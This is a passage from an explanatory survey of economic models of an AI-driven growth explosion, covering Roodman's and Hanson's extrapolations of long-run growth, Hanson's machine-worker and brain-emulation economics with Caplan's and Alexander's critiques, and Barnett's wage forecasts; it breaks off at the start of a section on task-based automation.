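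The tool's start page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the question of when human-level AI will arrive into four parts: whether it is possible at all, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how a nuclear war or other catastrophe might interrupt research, and how methods of boosting human brains might speed it up. The user draws a probability curve for each uncertain quantity, such as how much computation it takes to model a brain. The page also shows expert estimates, so a user who knows nothing about nuclear risk, for example, can use an expert's estimate.

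The program combines the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's chance of changing at any moment depends on the current state of the variables linked to it. For instance, a catastrophe changes the odds of AI arriving in the years that follow. The result is a spread of possible dates. According to Rayhawk and colleagues, many users found that the scenario they considered most likely had less than half of their total probability. Two people who disagreed about the date could also compare their answers to find which question caused the disagreement.

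The program treats a user's uncertainties as independent, a weakness its makers acknowledge in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Someone who is too optimistic about one technology is probably too optimistic about others. Suppose AI arrives early only if cheap hardware and good brain scans both arrive early, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance of early AI is 1 percent if the two are independent, but 10 percent if they always occur together. The program therefore gives too little probability to both very early and very late dates.

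It also stops when human-level AI appears, when a catastrophe occurs or when it reaches the year 2070, so it doesn't cover the economy afterwards, though its method would work there too. Suppose a person thinks A is equally likely to be 0.33, 1 or 3.33, with 25 percent saving and 5 percent wear. Growth is then 3.3, 20 or 78 percent. The average is 34 percent, which isn't close to any of the three cases. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now offers an interactive model of AI's future, and some simulators of the whole economy also have adjustable settings.

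### Output paths drawn from quotations

Researchers can also turn a claim directly into a curve. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which argues for an economy that doesn't aim at growth, does this to show how widely expectations differ. Its curves are based on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; a model of task automation by the economists Korinek and Suh; estimates by the bank Goldman Sachs and the economist Daron Acemoglu; and the warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

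For each story, they wrote a rule that departs from the historical trend of 2.07 percent annual growth in world output per person. The last column shows the results, with output per person in 2024 set to 1. Under the trend alone, it would reach 1.70.

| Claim | Rule for the path | Level in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: growth of 30% a year or more | 15% in 2027, then 30% a year | about 500 |
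| Korinek and Suh: 18% a year after full automation | Growth rate rises in a straight line to 18% by 2045 | about 16 |
| Goldman Sachs: 7% more output over ten years | 2.74% a year for ten years, then the trend | 1.82 |
| Acemoglu: roughly 1.25% more output over ten years | 2.19% a year from 2026 on | 1.75 |
| Yudkowsky: 5% a year, then extinction | Same as Korinek and Suh until 2030, then zero | 0 |

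The conversion makes the claims comparable, and because O'Neill and colleagues publish their rules, anyone can see their choices, some of which are debatable. Aschenbrenner also thought "multiple doublings a year" quite possible, and even two doublings would mean growth of 300 percent. Acemoglu's estimate covers the United States over ten years, but the path applies it to the whole world and never ends the boost. Yudkowsky wrote that "growth stays at 5%/year" until everybody dies, but the path starts near 2 percent, rises steadily and puts the end in 2031.

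These are assumed curves without a mechanism, even where the original work had one, as Korinek and Suh's did. Aschenbrenner's path contains no saving, so it can't be used to work out what would happen if people saved less. The machine model can be used to calculate what such growth would require, and readers can then debate whether those conditions are plausible. For output to rise by 30 percent from one year to the next with A at 0.33 and wear at 5 percent, owners would have to save about 94 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, machines would have to become nearly four times cheaper.

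### Choosing equations to reach a conclusion

Sandberg defends formal models of the singularity because they "force us to show our assumptions". He thinks predicting the outcome may matter less than seeing how it changes when an assumption changes. The machine example supports his point, since a storyteller can leave out replication cost and saving without anyone noticing.

But a modeller who states every assumption openly may still have chosen them to get a particular answer. The three versions of the machine model below all set A at 3.33, saving at 25 percent and wear at 5 percent, and differ only in how machines combine with land.

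| Role of land | Output growth at the start | Highest output, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed | 78% | No limit |
| 10% share, elasticity of substitution 1 | 70% | About 100 billion times |
| 10% share at the start, elasticity 0.5 | 70% | 9.5 times |

Someone who already expects an explosion will find the top row natural, while a sceptic will prefer the bottom row. Both can publish models with correct algebra, so a reader who checks only the algebra will find no error in either model.

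Sandberg warns of "biased model selection": people who believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to try fitting models that produce it. He found economists doing the reverse. Hakenes and Irmen studied the equation

growth of knowledge per year = g × X^φ,

where X is the stock of knowledge and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. They required that knowledge never become infinite at a finite date, and that it never have started from zero at one. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions, and it gives ordinary exponential growth. Sandberg objects, much as Ord does, that a simplified model need not hold for all time.

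As with the elasticity of substitution, data may not settle whether φ is above 1. If g is 2 percent and knowledge starts at 1, then after 50 years knowledge reaches 2.59 when φ is 0.9, 2.72 when φ is 1, and 2.87 when φ is 1.1. Yet knowledge becomes infinite after 500 years when φ is 1.1 and always stays finite when φ is 1.

Whether a model produces a singularity can also depend on which quantities it takes as given. In one of Kurzweil's models, knowledge grows with the help of computing resources, which grow exponentially regardless of how much knowledge there is. Knowledge then grows faster than exponentially but stays finite. Sandberg points out that if knowledge also increased the resources, as it plausibly would, the equations would have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil had doubted that infinite information was possible and tentatively ruled out growth that fast.

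Modellers can't avoid having expectations, but they can solve the model again with the equation someone who disagrees with them would have chosen, and publish both results.

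## Extrapolating from the history of economic growth

Several researchers have fitted curves to thousands or even millions of years of population or world output and extended them beyond the present. They use such long periods because fifty years of data is hardly enough to distinguish exponential growth from growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Extrapolation is the simplest formal approach to a post-singularity economy, since it needs no assumptions about machines.

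Economic growth has clearly sped up over the long run. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia. Researchers disagree about how growth sped up. Some fit a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates continuously and has a finite-time singularity. Robin Hanson fits a series of long eras of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

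### A population curve that ended in 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known hyperbolic curve in the journal Science. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains their reasoning. Exponential growth requires no contact between people: if two villages each grow by 1 percent a year, so does their combined population. But people also copy each other's inventions, and a larger population has more inventions to copy. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate depend on the size of the population, y:

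growth rate of y = s × y^B.

Here s sets the overall speed and B measures the effect of scale. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the solution is

y = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B),

which becomes infinite at the date t_c. They fitted this curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and put t_c at Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that they were partly joking.

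Their fit had B close to 1, so population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Starting from 3 billion people in 1960, such a curve reaches 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The real population was about 7 billion in 2010. The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, eight years after the article appeared, and has since fallen by half.

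### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbolic curve an economic mechanism in 1993. In its simplest form, output Y depends on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land. Income per person stays at a subsistence level, ȳ, because any surplus leads to more children. Each person has some chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so technology improves faster when there are more people:

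Y = A × P^α

Y / P = ȳ

growth rate of A = g × P.

The first two lines imply that P^(1−α) = A/ȳ, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is 2/3, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology feeds about 3 percent more people. Substituting the third line gives

growth rate of P = [g/(1−α)] × P,

which is von Foerster's equation with B equal to 1. Kremer also estimated B from population figures covering a million years up to 1960. As Roodman reports, he got 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

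The second line of the model no longer holds. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, richer people began having fewer children around 1880, so more output no longer led to more people. Models of this kind predict that growth should stop accelerating soon after such a change, and it has been roughly constant since about 1900. Kremer's mechanism can therefore explain both the long acceleration and its end, which the curve alone can't.

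### Adding chance to the curve

David Roodman applied the hyperbolic equation to output instead of population. His preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and end in 2019, with world output of $73.6 trillion.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer account of the work, shows how investment in technology can make growth accelerate. For example, an economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold. Exogenous growth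 models rule out this acceleration by fixing the rate at which technology improves.

History also contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman therefore added a random term:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock,

where δ is a small constant rate of decay. Each run of the equation produces a different possible history, and in some of them growth takes off thousands of years earlier than in others. He estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

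Roodman had hoped that chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But in his model, starting from 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is only about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BC moves the median to 2041, and adding annual data since 1950 as well moves it to 2060.

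Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, because inventions take time to spread and even a short delay keeps output finite. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might rise or fall enormously. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than a predicted date for the explosion.

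His tests also show where the equation fits badly. For each of a series of years, he fitted the equation to earlier data and compared that year's actual output with the simulated histories. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, while output since 1990 has been low compared with them. An equation with smooth acceleration therefore underestimates the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth, as one would expect if growth had jumped to a new rate and stayed there.

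### A sequence of exponential eras

Hanson's method assumes jumps of this kind. It replaced his earlier extrapolation, which projected a rising savings rate forward to about 2150. Bostrom objected that the trend rested on only three usable data points. Hanson didn't dispute this and replied that he was now working on a model with several exponentials.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. For the period before 10,000 BC he substituted newer population estimates, going back to 2 million BC. He then looked for the combination of exponential curves that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output.

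To join two eras, he used the same CES form that economists use for combining machines and workers:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x is the older mode of growth and y the newer one. A high value of a makes the switch sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. His best fit had a = 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. He suggested that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

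| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The first row is based on fossils rather than the output data. Hanson included it as a possible earlier era because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until large brains had evolved.

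Hanson reports an average error of 1.7 percent for this curve, against 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison is biased towards Hanson's curve, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. Still, he was right that the hyperbola misses the long periods of fairly steady growth.

The 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's formula applies at the full industrial growth rate of 11 percent a year, which the world economy has never come close to. The formula gives farming and industry equal weight in 2020, so its growth rate for that year is about halfway between their two rates, or 5.5 percent. The shift to industry is so gradual that growth doesn't reach nine tenths of the full industrial rate until the 2230s.

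### The step to a doubling time of two weeks

Hanson estimated the growth rate of the next mode by assuming that it would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

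The estimate is precise because three numbers are similar, but one of them compares brains with economies, and the estimate uses only two transitions between modes of economic growth. It also depends on how he joined the curves. When he added four exponentials instead, the fit was almost as good, with an average error of 1.8 percent. But industry then had a doubling time of 15 years, and the same reasoning gave a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In the abstract of a version of the same paper, he is more cautious, writing only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

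The doubling time of a week to a month in his IEEE Spectrum article depends on the same choice. The article gives the economy's current doubling time as 15 years, and dividing that by the past speed-ups of 250-fold and 60-fold gives three weeks and three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from a doubling time near 6.3 years.

Roodman notes that Hanson's curve also leads to a singularity if the pattern continues indefinitely. If each mode lasts for ten doublings and grows 150 times faster than the one before, the industrial mode lasts 63 years, the next five months, the next about a day and the one after that ten minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 64 years. Hanson projects only one or a few more jumps because he expects physical limits to end the sequence within decades.

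### Checking the dates

Hanson's estimates of when the next mode would begin are much less precise than his estimate of its speed. If industry increased world output by as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Using the number of doublings in brain size instead gives 2072. Counting only each mode's doublings while it was dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In June 1998, announcing an early version of the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that the economy might shift "within the next 50 years or so" (by about 2048) to a doubling time between one month and four years.

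Hanson's paper also mentions a date in the mid-2020s, which he took from the computer scientists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. They expected desktop computers to match the raw computing power of a human brain by then, and Hanson mentions this as a possible time for computers to replace most human labour. Citing his separate model of machine labour, he adds that economic doubling times "might then fall to a year or so". Output would have to grow by 41 to 100 percent a year to double in one or two years. The shift has not happened on that schedule. The world economy grew by roughly 3 percent in 2025 and is growing at about that rate in 2026, so output would take around 23 years to double.

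Both fitted curves also give a growth rate for 2026 without any new growth mode. Hanson's formula gives 5.7 percent. A smooth hyperbola grows at a rate of 1/(B × years remaining until infinity), so with Roodman's B of 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, growth should now be nearly 9 percent. Restarting the same hyperbola from today's output, which is roughly 22 percent above that of 2019, moves infinity to about 2051, a delay of four years over the seven years since 2019.

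Hanson tried a longer test by fitting his models to data that ended in 1900. World output rose 37-fold during the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise, but the version he preferred predicted only a 22-fold rise because it put the switch to industry 40 years too late. He concluded that the estimates of growth rates were more reliable than the estimates of timing.

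### Ancient numbers

Nobody measured world output for most of history, so researchers estimate population and multiply it by an assumed income per person near subsistence. Population estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because Roodman found that authors had largely copied and adjusted one another's figures. He filled gaps in the data on income per person before 1500 by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

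The figures before 10,000 BC are worse. Hanson rejected older estimates as "forty year old speculations", but Roodman found problems with their replacements. One, a population of about 10,000 some 2 million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, so it may leave out other humans alive at the time. Another, half a million people around 750,000 BC, seems to result from an arithmetical error, because the inhabited area and population density in the original study multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so the population would have shrunk between those two dates instead of growing steadily.

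Roodman's results also change when he includes the earliest figures. Simulated histories that start in 1 million BC then have a 98 percent chance of never taking off. He thinks the equation probably leaves out something important, such as the invention of language, though it is also possible that humanity was extremely lucky.

Roodman and AI Impacts both defend the broader finding. Roodman tested his results by multiplying his earliest figures by about 2.7 and, separately, dividing them by the same amount, with smaller changes for later dates. Neither change affected his results much. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise found that Hanson's objections to the figures before 10,000 BC did not seem to affect its overall conclusions. The data are good enough to show that growth sped up, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it did so smoothly or in jumps.

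### What would cause the next jump?

Ben Garfinkel, who examined these arguments in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, doubts that one variable, a noise term and a few fixed numbers can describe ten thousand years of economic history. Roodman answers that people forecast better when they combine the details of a case with the record of similar cases. This supports giving the curves some weight, but the record contains only one world economy, and the dispute is about whether its next century will resemble its past.

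Even the more recent record doesn't settle which curve to extrapolate. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, grows by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. An economy whose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2 percent at first but only 1 percent after fifty years. He models the distant past as a series of straight lines with different slopes. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that the additive model described productivity better than an exponential one across countries and periods, even when they started by assuming it was unlikely. Extrapolating a straight line implies that percentage growth will keep slowing unless something changes the slope.

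These curves don't show what that something would be. In a comment on Vinge's singularity that Hanson collected in 1998, Alexander Chislenko called projection without a mechanism "just a mental exercise". He and his son had once calculated how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko also suspected that people choose to plot whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computing power.

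Hanson accepts that a growth curve can't identify what will cause the next great jump in growth. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he estimates that an economy has millions of possible feedback loops, and notes that at most about five have ever caused such a jump. Being able to imagine a loop, such as intelligent machines designing more intelligent machines, is therefore poor evidence that it will cause the next one. His own candidate is the manufacture of artificial workers. Factories can already double the stock of many kinds of equipment in weeks or months, but the supply of people to use it grows slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, he thinks the economy could double every month or so.

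## An economy in which workers can be copied

Hanson modeled the economics of manufactured workers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper that Sandberg dates to 1998. He adapted a standard economic growth model so that machines could serve as workers. With numbers he considered conservative, annual growth rises from 4.3 percent to 45 percent.

### Adding machines to the workforce

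In Hanson's model, output Y depends on technology and three inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. Computers get their own term because their price has long fallen much faster than other prices. Hanson then splits labour in two:

L = H + U.

H is human labour and U is machine labour. Ordinary computers, which only make workers more productive, stay in M.

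People can consume output or turn it into more capital:

Y = C + (change in K) + P × (change in M + change in U),

where C is consumption and P is the cost of a unit of computing, measured in other goods.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71 percent. He chose diminishing returns to keep growth steady and his estimates low. This is equivalent to giving land and other fixed inputs a share of 23 percent, several times the share Trammell and Korinek give for natural resources today.

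### When a machine worker pays for itself

Suppose a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 10 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. The buyer gives up interest at a rate of $100 a year and loses resale value at a rate of $347. The computer must therefore earn $447 a year, or the buyer would do better to wait. In general, it must earn

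(I + d) × P,

where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall.

While human workers cost less than this, nobody builds machine workers, and U is zero. The human wage is then αY/H, so it rises with output per person, by 2.8 percent a year with Hanson's numbers. Once the wage reaches the cost of a machine worker, investors start building them. If the wage were any higher, each extra machine would make a profit, so investors would keep building until the profit disappeared. This is the arbitrage condition:

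wage = (I + d) × P.

If the interest rate is steady, the wage now falls as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. After ten years it is one thirty-second of what it was.

General technology, A, does not appear in the last equation. An invention that makes workers more productive leads investors to build more machine workers, until the wage falls back to the cost of a machine.

In the model, a machine that initially costs a hundred times as much as the worker it could replace becomes competitive after about 12 years, because the wage is rising and the machine's cost is falling. The model therefore doesn't require a specific date for the invention of machine intelligence.

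### From 4.3 percent to 45 percent

Combining these equations gives the steady growth rate of output:

growth = (growth of A + human share × growth of H + computer share × d) / (1 − β − computer share).

Before machine labour, the human share is 0.25 and the computer share is 0.02. Afterwards, human labour is a negligible part of the workforce, so its share moves to computers. Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 percent. He also tries a version in which customers insist on human service in some jobs, so humans keep a share of 0.05.

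| | Before machine labour | After | After, with some human-only jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Human population | 0.38% | 0 | 0.08% |
| Cheaper computers | 0.69% | 9.36% | 7.62% |
| Total | 2.07% | 10.36% | 8.70% |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

The division accounts for the extra output that people invest in more capital. Machine labour makes the divisor smaller because investors can expand the workforce along with the factories.

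In the middle case, output grows 90-fold in ten years, but the number of workers, nearly all of them machines, grows about 2,900-fold, so output per worker falls as fast as the wage. Humans could still get richer if they kept a fixed share of the capital.

Human-only jobs slow growth only moderately, but they reverse the result for wages. If humans keep 5 percent of output, their wages rise with output, by almost 30 percent a year. Even if their share fell overnight from 25 percent to 5 percent, cutting wages to a fifth of their previous level, wages would recover in under six years.

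Hanson also tried raising all three shares by 20 percent and lowering technology growth to keep the starting growth rate the same. The doubling time after the switch then falls from 18 months to less than six. The shares now add up to 0.92, so diminishing returns slow growth much less.

### What the model takes from outside

Hanson chose the rate at which computer prices fall, and most of the 45 percent comes from that choice. With his other numbers unchanged, slower falls give these results:

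| Computer prices halve every | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% |

In the last row, firms can still build as many workers as they like, but the growth rate rises by only about 50%. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that being able to make workers quickly "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". In his equations, growth rates rise that much only if diminishing returns are weaker than he assumed.

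He also assumes that firms can instantly produce any kind of capital, including machine workers, and that capital never wears out. But chip factories take years to build. While hardware was scarce, its owners could charge more for it than it cost to make, and human wages could stay higher too. The interest rate matters less. If it jumped from 10 to 50 percent when growth took off, the wage would get a one-time boost of nearly double, which falling computer prices would undo in about two years.

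Finally, investors must be able to count on being repaid. They may own the machines, or the machines may be free agents who pay off the debt from their construction. Hanson's equations are the same in both cases, but they leave out theft, confiscation and revolt.

### A small change that removes the answer

The model so far assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate. Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, in which technology improves with experience. General technology rises with total past output raised to the power φ, and computer prices fall with the total number of computers ever made raised to the power ψ. Reproducing the old growth rate of 4.3 percent requires a φ of about 0.23 and a ψ of about 0.89, which means that each doubling of the number of computers ever made cuts their price by 46 percent.

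Steady growth becomes

growth = (human share × growth of H) / (1 − β − φ − computer share/(1 − ψ)).

Since 1 − ψ is only about 0.11, each bit of labour that moves from humans to computers counts about nine times over in the divisor:

| Human share | Divisor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.087 | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 0.042 | 8 years |
| 0.241 | 0.006 | 13 months |
| 0.240 | below zero | no steady growth |

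Cutting the human share to 0.241 would reduce the doubling time from 16 years to 14 with fixed rates of improvement, but to 13 months with learning by doing. At a share of 0.240, the growth rate keeps rising and never settles.

Statisticians can't measure labour's share of output to a tenth of a percentage point, and ψ is even harder to measure. With the human share at 0.241 and φ at 0.23, the doubling time is 5.4 years if ψ is 0.88 and 15 months if it is 0.89. If ψ is 0.90, there is no steady growth. The 13-month figure is therefore worthless as a forecast. The model gives a good reason to think that learning by doing would make growth speed up more, but we can't tell from it whether growth would settle at a fast steady rate or accelerate endlessly.

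### Losing jobs one at a time

In the simple model, machine workers enter every job at once. Hanson's second version ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and take over more as they get cheaper. In IEEE Spectrum, he compared this to a rising sea, which can climb a steep coast for years with little effect and then flood a wide plateau.

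In his example, the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years. At the same rates, this would take two years if the advantage were equal in all jobs, and more than ten if it differed a hundredfold. Brain emulations would make the advantage nearly equal across jobs, because a copy of a person should be about as good as that person at everything.

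Wages also depend on how humans' advantage over computers varies across jobs. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it has no limit and rises steeply enough from job to job, wages can keep rising.

### From equations to a whole society

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tries to describe daily life in such an economy. He assumes that firms can cheaply emulate brains, copy the emulations ("ems") and run them at different speeds. He also assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them beyond small tweaks, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. He then applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to one question at a time, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation.

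Hanson's prediction about wages is the one most closely tied to the equations. He expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware once firms have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs and found about a thousand useful tweaks. This assumes that nobody restricts copying. If a government or a cartel of the best workers could limit the number of copies, they could keep wages well above that cost.

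Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) reports that doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10 percent but traffic congestion costs by 34 percent. Emulations can avoid traffic by meeting in virtual reality, so he expects most of them to live in a few enormous cities. He assumes that congestion is the main limit on cities now and that emulations gain as much from living close together as people do.

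Third, Hanson concludes from the need for breaks that many tasks will be designed to last about an hour. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes his reasoning that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest, so about a tenth of the working day should be rest. This holds only if an emulated mind tires like the human it was copied from.

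Each claim in the book has its own premise, which makes the method easy to check. A reader who rejects the claim about breaks can still accept the one about wages. Hanson expected that, if his main assumptions held, his analysis would be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations.

### Would employers copy docile workers?

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thought Hanson had picked the wrong people to copy. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, he asked why firms wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, who work constantly and never complain. He thought that if they did, at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong.

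Caplan also expected most emulations to be slaves. He argued that few people would regard them as human, so the law would not protect them. Employers could run a few dozen copies of a worker with their lives at stake to see what the worker can do, then threaten every other copy with pain for doing less.

Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Owners have used close control and pain mainly for simple physical work, such as picking cotton or rowing galleys. For complex jobs, they usually gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of their earnings. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs. He also expects the first emulations to be made from successful people who volunteer for a scan that destroys their brains, and they would hardly volunteer if they expected slavery. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he added that threats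 of pain don't motivate the few hundred most productive people alive, who are his model for emulations.

Hanson has the better evidence about existing workplaces. But history provides little evidence about Caplan's method, because no slave owner could run the same worker dozens of times under different threats and keep the version that worked best. Hanson's point about volunteers is stronger for the first generation of emulations than for later ones because, as he admits, a single enslaved emulation could supply copies for a whole sector.

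In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson recounts that Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged them 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 63 percent from Caplan's own list, and half of that came from Caplan's view that emulations would be literally robot-like. The assumption about who gets copied therefore matters a great deal to the book but little to the growth equations, which require only workers who do the job at the going price.

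Caplan also attacked the growth estimate. For the book, Hanson chose a doubling time of one month, based partly on a 3D printer that could make half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in five weeks. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, would get in the way, and that he would be amazed if growth even doubled. Hanson answered that one could have said the same before farming and before industry. This is a fair reply to the claim that growth can't jump, but it doesn't support a doubling time of one month. A printer is also much easier to copy than an economy with mines and power stations. Binder estimated a doubling time of about a year from input-output tables that include those industries, assuming today's methods and free labour.

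### How long would the workers stay human?

Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time, but a typical emulation would experience a year as a millennium because it runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Something else, perhaps a more advanced AI, would then replace this society.

Alexander thought that recognisably human workers would disappear much sooner. Hanson allows small tweaks to emulated minds, and Alexander expected employers to use them, for example to suppress sexual desire, "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em". Simulated stimulants would keep workers thinking only about their task. Researchers could also experiment on thousands of copies and restore any they damaged. He expected the resulting workers not to fall in love or take holidays, which would make most of Hanson's social detail irrelevant.

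In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that these human traits are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and people whose minds wander notice problems they would miss if they stayed focused. Such traits evolved because they helped people compete, so he expects employers to keep most of them and adapt them for new uses.

A reader's comment below the reply identifies a weakness in it. If one altered emulation does the same work with 10 percent less computing, its copies can take over a whole industry, even if most human traits are useful, as Hanson argues, and nearly every other alteration makes workers worse. Hanson relies on the same logic when he predicts that the thousand most productive people will supply most of the workforce.

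Alexander also doubted that emulations would arrive before other AI. He pointed out that engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds, and that researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm. So far he has been right about the order. AI systems that aren't copied from any brain now do a growing range of mental work, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

### Workers copied from nobody

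Hanson's claims about breaks, cities and the character of workers don't carry over to such systems, because they depend on human minds. A language model doesn't need rest after an hour, and it has no childhood or career for an employer to select. The equations carry over much better, because they don't refer to brains and U can stand for any machine that does a human's job.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a similar result for AI in general. He starts from a wage equation of the same type:

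wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Since a is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage, while more capital and better technology raise it. Wages could fall quickly because AI workers might multiply as fast as computer chips, while railways and factories take much longer to build. In the long run, Barnett expects land and energy to run short and technology to approach physical limits, which would push wages down again. He estimates a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

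Barnett thinks that rapid innovation might raise wages for many years before they fall. This can't happen in Hanson's model, because investors respond to every improvement by building more machines until the wage falls back to the cost of a machine. But the model assumes that they can build machines instantly. If factories can't keep up with the demand for machine workers, better technology can raise human wages until the supply catches up, as Barnett expects.

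In the past, hunger limited how far wages could fall, because workers who couldn't feed themselves died, which left fewer people competing for jobs. Machine workers need only hardware and power. If those cost less than food, the number of machine workers can keep growing even after wages fall too low to keep a person alive.

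## Automation task by task: output, wages and bottlenecks

In Hanson's second version, machines take over one job after another. Most economists who study automation divide jobs further into tasks, which machines take over one at a time. An accountant, for example, enters figures, checks them and explains them to clients, and software could enter the figures long before it could explain them.

In the standard task model, output needs every task, and doing more of one makes up only poorly for doing less of another. Suppose there are n equally important tasks, x₁ is the amount done of the first, and so on. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5,

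output = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

This is the CES function again, with tasks in place of capital and labour. If a task goes undone, its term becomes infinite and output falls to zero. If machines do an unlimited amount of a task, its term disappears, but the others remain.

### Making nine tasks out of ten free

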